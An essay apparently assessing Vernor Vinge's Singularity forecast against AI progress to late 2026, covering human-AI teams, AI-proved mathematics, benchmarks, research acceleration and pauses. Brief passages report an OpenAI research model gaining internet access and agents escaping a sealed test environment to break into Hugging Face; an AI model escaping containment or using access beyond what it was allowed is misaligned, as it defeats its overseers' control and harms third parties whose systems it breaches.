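Vinge thought that ideas would spread ever faster and that "even the most radical will quickly become commonplace". When he began writing, it seemed easy to think of ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed closer to eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. He expected the Singularity to loom larger "till the notion becomes a commonplace".

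People who run AI companies and governments now commonly talk about the Singularity. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The next month Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that superintelligence was in sight. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a budget conference in May 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

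Company heads have a motive to make their products sound momentous, and officials who ask for money or new powers may have a similar motive. Their statements are still good evidence that the idea has spread, which is all this sign requires, but not that the event is close.

Whether radical ideas now spread faster is harder to establish. The "AI 2027" scenario, which describes AI systems taking over AI research, came out on 3 April 2025. In an interview published on 21 May, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read it. Seven weeks is far less than Vinge's eighteen months. But the underlying ideas spread slowly. Good's intelligence explosion took 61 years to get from his 1965 paper to Qiushi, and Vinge's Singularity took 42 years to get from Omni magazine to Altman's essay. Vinge's prediction that the Singularity would become a commonplace has come true. His prediction of a general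 speed-up has at best partly come true, because the evidence for it consists of hand-picked examples.

Vinge also predicted that critics of machine intelligence would "have good press" for a while, because hardware had not yet matched the brain. They still had good press long after supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005. In 2021, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, one of the best-known criticisms of language models, argued that such models stitch together likely sequences of words without any reference to meaning.

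Vinge's prediction about the arts has only partly come true. Science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not plausibly describe a world run by minds greater than their own. Vinge expected other creative people to face the same problem, and he had heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. Their worry was reasonable, since anyone can now make a spectacular image or video by typing a sentence. But artists' main complaints about AI have been about pay, credit and the use of their work. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly to limit studios' use of AI, and they were concerned more about competition from machines than about the difficulty of imagining the future.

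### People and computers as a team

Vinge listed several projects to advance intelligence amplification (IA), which he considered "a much easier road" than pure AI. One was to let human–computer teams play in chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone in 1993, and he wondered how much better a person could do with such a program. In his later notes, Vinge pointed out that Good had proposed such teams in 1965.

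Garry Kasparov tried the idea in León, Spain, in June 1998, when he and Veselin Topalov played a match with each using a computer for help. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 the website Playchess held an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a weak player who used a computer well could beat a strong player who used one less well. So Vinge was right for a few years, when a team of people and computers could play better chess than any person or computer alone.

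The advantage did not last, because chess programs improved until even grandmasters had little to add. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a machine is right in a share *a* of cases and its human partner overrules it in a share *o*. In the overruled cases, let the human be right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*. The team is then right in a share

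*a* + *o* × (*h* − *m*)

of all cases. The team beats the machine only if *h* is greater than *m*, so the person has to know *when* the machine is wrong. If the machine is right 95% of the time and the person overrules it in one case in ten, with *h* at 50% and *m* at 80%, the team scores 92%. It would have done better without the person.

Experiments outside chess fit this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most used AI much weaker than today's.

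Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested 1,298 members of the British public on medical scenarios. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Many model users left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the reply.

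Other teams of people and AI have done well. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. On product-development problems, one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI amplified what one person could do, but the researchers did not test AI alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the person contributed.

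Two of Vinge's other projects became part of daily life. He wanted people to be able to use computers and networks without staying in one place, which smartphones now allow. He also wanted people to treat the internet as "a combination human/machine tool", and thought it might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. His example was system administrators solving each other's problems on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. People later helped each other on a far larger scale through Wikipedia and the programmers' site Stack Overflow. This collaboration has not produced a superhuman intelligence, but companies trained language models on the text people wrote there, which supplied much of what AI learned from. Many programmers now ask a model questions they once asked each other.

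Direct links to the brain have lagged. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help people paralysed by strokes. In *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (2023), Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues described an implant that let a woman paralysed by a stroke produce 78 words a minute from a vocabulary of 1,024. Each word carries at most 10 bits, so the rate was at most 78 × 10 / 60 = 13 bits per second, before counting errors. That rate helps the patient a great deal but is far too slow to merge a mind with a computer.

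Vinge therefore seems to have been wrong about the route. IA did have the advantage of starting from a working mind, but he overlooked that when a person and a computer work as a team, only the computer improves. AI also got the head start he expected only IA to have, because language models learned from what people had written.

None of this counts against his date, which covers all four routes. If an AI becomes superhuman in 2029 while enhanced people are still rare, his date will have been correct even though he was wrong about the route. People still direct and check much of the work at AI companies, so IA may yet prove to have contributed.

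### The arrival

Vinge expected the Singularity to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution. He expected its trigger to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and imagined one of them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters". He added that if computers were built into enough everyday objects by then, everything people had made might seem to wake up suddenly.

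So far AI has improved publicly and in steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, each clearly more capable than the last. None of the earlier models was "catatonic", as Vinge imagined a surprised researcher saying of the models before the breakthrough. Altman called the Singularity "gentle" because progress has been gradual, and Moravec had expected the change to feel smooth.

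There have been smaller surprises. ChatGPT resembled Vinge's joke, since OpenAI had mostly adjusted a model it already had. OpenAI's staff considered it a polished version of two-year-old technology and did not expect the public's reaction, according to MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well.

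Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all of them right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes 60%. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a leap when only finished tasks count. Even if this explanation is right, a user who needs the whole task done still experiences a sudden change.

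Nobody can judge this prediction until the event happens, because Vinge was describing the last step, not the approach to it. The approach has been more gradual than his essay suggests, though a company could still make an abrupt advance that outsiders learn of only later. In his 2003 notes, Vinge allowed that a soft takeoff might last more than a century, and he thought people could plan for it much better than for a hard one. The hard takeoff that frightened him most was an arms race between two states, each with its own "manhattan project", in which the last few hours would contain the equivalent of decades of espionage.

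### Could anyone stop it?

Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because rivals would go ahead with whatever one country banned. He also thought that built-in safety rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

The clearest support came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading company paused. Musk founded his own AI company that month.

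OpenAI did pause some AI training in 2026. It announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (Axios, August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It then resumed with live internet access cut off during frontier training, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026).

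On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework.

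These cases hardly test Vinge's claim about competition. They refute only a cruder version, in which competition is too fierce for anyone to stop even briefly. The longest of these stops lasted 19 days, and it restricted the use of finished models, not the training of new ones. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American leaders, so a pause of two or three weeks gives Chinese developers little chance to catch up. A proper test would need a restriction that lasts longer than the leader's advantage, to see whether a rival went ahead or the leader gave in.

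Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists some counterexamples, technologies that people have held back from despite their apparent value, including human cloning and geoengineering. But a country that clones people gains little over one that does not, while better AI helps with almost everything that companies and armies do. Vinge's argument is therefore stronger for AI than for most of her examples, though he was too quick to call the outcome inevitable.

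Vinge left more room for choice than his remarks about laws suggest. He thought people could not prevent the Singularity but could set its "initial conditions", just as a small nudge can decide how an avalanche starts. OpenAI's autumn pause is closer to setting initial conditions than to prevention, because the company changed how it trains its models and then carried on.

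## Does any AI system of late 2026 meet the definition?

No AI system that outsiders have tested surpasses people at everything, so none meets the definition Vinge gave in 2010. Several have outdone human experts at particular kinds of intellectual work, though, and his 1993 wording was looser. His phrases suggest four tests, in roughly rising order of strictness:

- the system is superhuman in some important field;
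- it has a human-level mind that runs faster than a person's (weak superhumanity);
- it surpasses humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", as Vinge put it in 2010, which is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine;
- machine intellect drives progress, including the creation of better machines.

The order is rough because AI research requires only some abilities. A system could take over the work of improving AI while still writing poor novels.

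Vinge cannot have meant that superhuman ability in one field was enough, because he kept forecasting 2005 to 2030 after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. But chess is a small, closed game. Mathematics is a far larger field, and AI's results there in 2026 are the best argument that something superhuman has arrived.

### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed the next day that it was valid.

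It is harder to tell how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). He also described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). So a specialist chose the direction, at least at first, and Claude did much of the rest.

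Claude had less help in an earlier attempt at the hypothesis. *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and, when the first run failed, told it to "believe in yourself". The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised that figure to 67.2%. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the work, and Claude and another employee produced a version in Lean. Anthropic presented the result as an extension of mathematicians' existing ideas.

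Months before the November proof, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared his own proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still working through the 900-page draft. If it holds up, a person will have proved the hypothesis at about the same time as Claude and Alpöge, and nobody could cite the November proof as something beyond human ability. It is also not yet clear whether Claude invented anything deep. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Williams reports that the November proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains either.

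The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a cleaner case. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a computer looks for true-or-false values of *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions. It holds that for some fixed δ above zero, no algorithm can solve every such puzzle in fewer than about

2^(δ*n*) steps.

In other words, adding some fixed number of variables always doubles the work. An algorithm that refutes this claim would take 2^o(*n*) steps, so the average number of variables needed to double its work would grow without limit as puzzles grow.

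OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also had a refutation, and according to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Computer scientists had missed such an algorithm and had rested many results on the assumption that none existed.

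These results are enough to pass the test for a single field, as long as the field is proving theorems. They are also too numerous to be flukes, since OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. They came sooner than well-informed people expected. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a panel of skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would fall by the end of 2026. (Riemann is one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.)

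### Speed without a whole mind

Today's systems have the speed of Vinge's weakly superhuman mind, though they get it in a different way from the one he pictured.

Claude's August run lasted a day and a half, used about 60 subagents (copies working on parts of the job) and produced 31 million tokens, according to Axios. A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word, so the run produced roughly 23 million words in 36 hours. That is about 10,800 words a minute, far faster than any person can write. Each subagent averaged about 180 words a minute, only a little faster than ordinary speech, though it may have written in bursts and then waited for a program to finish. Most of the speed seems to have come from the number of copies.

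OpenAI went much further in September. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work by one person.

Running ten thousand copies of an AI system is different from having one mind that thinks ten thousand times faster. The faster mind speeds up every step of a task, but extra copies help little when the steps must happen in sequence. The difference may not matter much for problems that can easily be split into separate parts.

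AI systems of late 2026 lack the human-level mind that the definition requires. A mind like a person's can handle most kinds of work at least passably, and the evidence on whether these systems can is mixed.

### How broad is the ability?

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that professionals had already completed, and counted how often people judged the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

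Human level on this index is somewhere above 50%, depending on how often the judges see a tie, because two equally good freelancers doing the same projects would each match or beat the other at least half the time. The score of 41.3% is therefore closer to human level than it looks. A score of 100% would be superhuman, since the system would never do worse than the professional.

The research group Epoch AI got a less favourable result when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. Freelance projects usually come with a brief and a clear end, which work inside an organisation often lacks.

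ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar by placing it in small game-like environments and leaving it to work out the rules. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The gap of about 30 points between Astra's two scores makes it hard to say what the model itself can do. Because people can solve every environment, even the perfect score shows only that Astra matched people on this test.

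AI systems have caught up with professional human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the spring 2026 round, they had led by 20 points. AI systems also took the first two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). These results are unusually good evidence because no system can be trained on answers that don't exist yet.

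Controlling a body remains harder, though this matters less for Vinge's forecast than for Moravec's. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). A specialised system did better at narrower work. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

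The clearest intellectual weakness is judgement, meaning decisions that no program can mark right or wrong. In November METR updated its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers plausibly attribute this weakness to reinforcement learning's need for a reward. A computer can automatically check a proof or a program, but not whether a research question was worth asking.

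So no current system surpasses people in every dimension. One clear shortfall is enough to fail that test, and there are several.

### Does human-level AI already exist?

Vinge expected a machine to equal people first and surpass them shortly afterwards. Instead, AI systems have surpassed people at some things while remaining worse at others, and there may never be a distinct moment when they equal people. This has made human-level AI hard to define, and researchers have tried several definitions.

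*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses psychologists' theory of human intelligence to divide this standard into ten areas, such as reasoning, mathematics and memory, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories, and a system with that gap can score at most 90%. The equal weights are a convenience, and nobody has shown that auditory skill matters as much to intelligence as reasoning does.

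Other definitions are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's employee standard take a similar approach. More recently, OpenAI has named its targets after jobs. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", and it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

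François Chollet, who designed ARC Prize's tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He says AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Astra's score of 100% shows that it can solve one set of such tasks, but not that people can no longer invent others.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, published in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. They held that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every subject, since no person has either. They thought critics kept holding machines to standards they would never apply to other people. This is a strong argument against requiring AI to match the best human in each field. Since the paper appeared, AI systems have produced the Riemann proof and tied with professional forecasters,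 and most people could do neither.

The case against rests on a comparison with even an average employee, who learns the job over several months and remembers last week's mistakes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that AI is less reliable at this kind of work than benchmarks suggest. He compared AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, on benchmarks and in the companies' own data. At 80% success, the benchmark estimate was 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google, for the same models. For the best model available on 1 September, he put the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

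Naam lists some objections himself. Anthropic might be well ahead of the two companies he had data for, and some of the tasks in that data might be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot at such a high threshold. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect researcher could score no more than 80%.

Both sides are describing the same systems, and much of the dispute is about what an ordinary word should cover. Williams illustrates the difficulty by imagining AI that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggles to plan a wedding. The label matters less for Vinge's forecast, which requires greater-than-human intelligence, so a system that only just met a definition of AGI would not fulfil it.

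Unevenness also makes the event hard to date. Suppose that machines pass the best people at ability *i* in the year *tᵢ*. Then

date of the first superhuman ability = the smallest *tᵢ*,

date of superhumanity in every dimension = the largest *tᵢ*.

If chess and theorem-proving were the only two abilities, AI would have passed people at one in 1997 and at both in 2026, a gap longer than Vinge's window. Under the strict definition, Vinge's event happens only when AI passes people at the last remaining ability. By then, AI will probably be far ahead of them at nearly everything else, and the world may have changed a great deal. Until then, a critic could point to one remaining weakness and correctly say that the event hadn't happened.

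### Machines that improve machines

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to speed up its own improvement. Companies now report how much of their AI research is done by AI, so this prediction can be partly tested.

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in two parts, in September and November. The September part defines a "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The November part estimates that in October OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

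The 46% figure varies widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up $23,000 a day in agent costs. The 46% also excludes work that researchers chose not to give to agents, so it does not measure AI's share of the company's research.

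A simple calculation shows what such success rates are worth. Suppose a task takes a person *t* hours, checking the agent's attempt takes *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the average human time per task is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *t*.

If an agent succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks, and a person spends half an hour checking each attempt and redoes the failures, the 3 hours of human time per task falls to an average of 2.1, making the person about 1.4 times as fast. At a 79% success rate the person is about 2.7 times as fast, and at 25% only 1.1 times. The half-hour is an assumption, and the gain would be larger for tasks that a computer can check. But because people still spend time checking attempts and redoing failures, an agent can double its success rate in seven months without transforming the pace of research.

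METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured such a gain directly. Participants worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random, and had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from the newer model alone. The pilot was a small trial of the method on a single task, where success could be measured by timing the program.

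The best company-wide estimate comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. If the pace did double and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. At Tadepalli's upper limit of 50%, it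 would be 1.5 times.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This may not be the feedback Vinge described, because people may just be using a better tool. He wrote in 1993 that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. By that standard OpenAI's agents are tools, since people give them tasks and decide what to do with the results. But AI can also choose which experiments to run, unlike an ordinary tool. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research problems while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments.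 Claude used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Models do worse than researchers, however, on a similarly named test, Anthropic's TASTE. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model in the original study agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the decline may be partly noise. The test would also penalise a model with better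 judgement than the researchers whenever it disagreed with them. TasteVal avoids this by using experiments to determine the right answer, but it covers only problems that a few experiments can settle. Choosing which problems deserve a year's work is harder, and the evidence still suggests that people are better at it.

The runaway also needs more than a faster pace. If the first new generation of AI takes twelve months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before, then infinitely many generations take

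12 / (1 − *r*) months.

With *r* at one half, all the generations arrive within two years, though physical limits would stop the process well short of infinity. If AI instead doubled the speed of research once and sped it up no further, each generation would take six months, and twenty would take ten years. Anthropic's record shows one acceleration in about a year, which is consistent with either case. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But OpenAI warned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for coding and experiments.

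AI companies are probably at an early stage of the feedback Vinge described. AI does enough of the intellectual work to change how fast better AI arrives, but that speed still depends partly on work done by people. Anthropic describes its own position similarly. *When AI builds itself* follows its staff from writing all their own code, to copying snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write entire files, and treats full self-improvement as still to come.

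### People and AI as one system

Vinge's second route was a large network that "wakes up" together with its users. The results that are awkward for a strict definition of machine superintelligence fit this route rather well. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together, and neither is known to have proved it alone. As one project for intelligence amplification, Vinge suggested connecting teams so that they work better than their individual members, and thinking of the group as a "combination organism". His 2010 notes paraphrase the novelist David Brin's idea that computers might supply the processing power while people keep supplying the desires and goals. That is close to how OpenAI divides its research between staff and agents. If this route counts, it is no objection that people still set the aims.

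The description is too broad. The members of a university with a good library also achieve together what none of them could alone, and nobody calls the university a superhuman mind. In 2010 Vinge already saw "radical intellectual change" in people connected to the cloud but still placed the Singularity in the future, so he did not consider a powerful combination sufficient.

One possible test is whether people with AI outperform the best groups of people without it across most intellectual work. They clearly do in proving theorems, and METR's pilot suggests that better models are widening the gap in programming. Nobody has compared the two on a useful scale in research judgement or the open-ended work of an organisation. A mathematician with sixty subagents also looks more like a manager with staff than like the single agent with its own aims that "waking up" implies.

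| Test | Main evidence | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman in an important field | Claude found an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input; Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis | Met for proving theorems |
| Human-level mind run faster | About 10,000 agents solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours; none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee | Fast enough, but not yet a whole human-level mind |
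| Better than people in every intellectual and creative dimension | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index; a tie with professional forecasters; METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful | Not met |
| Machine intellect drives progress | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, probably with much of the gain due to AI; OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks; people set priorities | Partly met |
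| People and AI together as a superhuman entity | Human–AI teams lead in mathematics; little evidence for open-ended work | Arguable, because Vinge gave no usable criterion |

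## How have commentators scored the forecast so far?

Since 2023, most commentators on the Singularity have argued about whether it has begun, often meaning different things by the word, rather than whether Vinge's dates were right. The few who did consider his dates could reach opposite conclusions, because he gave a soft deadline of 2023 and a firmer one of 2030.

### Missed in 2023

Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed AI predictions, marks Vinge's forecast "Closed". Its entry, *Vernor Vinge*, quotes the abstract of the 1993 paper and gives 2023 as the predicted arrival, without mentioning 2030. The stated reason for closing the case is that the thirty years ended without superhuman intelligence or the end of the human era.

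This misreads the quoted sentences, in which Vinge promised only the "technological means" by 2023 and put the end of the human era later. The archive could have made a better case from the body of the essay, where he wrote that superhuman intelligence itself would be created within thirty years. That prediction was wrong, since the best public model in March 2023, GPT-4, fell far short of human-level AI.

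The ambiguity was clear long before the deadline. Wood (2008) wrote in *Anticipating the singularity* that the event would happen by 2023 if Vinge was right, then added the range 2005 to 2030 in brackets.

Wood also repeated a calculation by Geordie Rose, of the computer company D-Wave, that shows why a claim about "means" is hard to score. Rose compared how long two machines would take to factor a 75-digit number. The BlueGene/L supercomputer would need ten years with the best method of 1977, while an Apple II, a home computer from 1977, would need only three years with the best method of 2007. People in 1977 therefore had a capable machine but not the method, so whether they had the "means" depends on whether the word includes know-how.

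If it does, people probably lacked the means in March 2023. If better methods cut the computation needed sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the saving over the 3.7 years to late 2026 comes to

6^3.7 ≈ 750.

A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2026 would therefore have taken about 7.5 × 10²⁸ with the methods of March 2023. Even at its theoretical peak, xAI's 2024 data centre would need about 24 years to perform that many operations, and the model would still fall short of Vinge's strict definition. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, which is also within the uncertainty, the same run would take less than two years.

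Vinge's defenders can cite OpenAI's Sam Altman (2025), who wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the least likely part of the work was over, and that the insights behind GPT-4 and a later model, o3, would "take us very far". If he is right, and somebody builds a superhuman intelligence in 2028 mainly from ideas already in use in 2023, it would be fair to say that the means existed in outline by the soft deadline.

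A critic can also argue for a miss without relying on either of the thirty-year sentences. If Vinge had spread his confidence evenly over the 26 calendar years from 2005 to 2030, about 85% of it would have gone to years that are now over. He may have expected an early date, too. Suppose he gave a 75% chance to arrival by 2023 and 8% to the ten years after that. Once 2023 had passed, the chance of arrival in the next ten years would be

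8 / (100 − 75) = 32%.

On those numbers, a superhuman intelligence in 2029 would fall inside Vinge's range but in a period he had thought unlikely, so he would deserve credit for the range but not much for his central guess.

### On course for 2030

Vinge's admirers have mostly praised his foresight without checking his dates. In his 2024 tribute, More repeated the range Vinge gave in 1997 without saying how it was faring. He wrote that the world of *Rainbows End*, Vinge's 2006 novel about the near future, was "very nearly here", but he was judging a different prediction. Orban, publishing his old interview the same year, called the challenge of handling the Singularity "more urgent than ever", which is about its importance rather than its timing.

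Mark Pesce, a technologist who knew Vinge, came closer to a verdict in *Peri-Singular* (2026). He had argued that the Singularity would have a fairly long run-up, and Vinge called him a "Gradualist" for it. Pesce places the world of 2026 in that run-up, between a time when the Singularity was unthinkable and a time when people will be unable to think of anything else. Pesce writes that Vinge "would not be surprised" by the present, in which people feel more overwhelmed every day. But he says this period has no definite length, so his account would fit a Singularity in 2060 as well as one in 2029.

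Some readers who came across the 1993 essay after the release of ChatGPT found its dates prescient. Their best argument is that 2030 has become easier to believe as it has come closer, which is unusual for a forecast about AI. As of late 2026, machines do original mathematics and a large share of AI research, which none did in 2010. This is evidence in Vinge's favour, but it doesn't yet settle whether he was right, because saying he is on course means forecasting the next four years.

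### Already happening

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment during a security evaluation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that days after OpenAI disclosed this, Altman told the podcast Relentless that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including the break-in.

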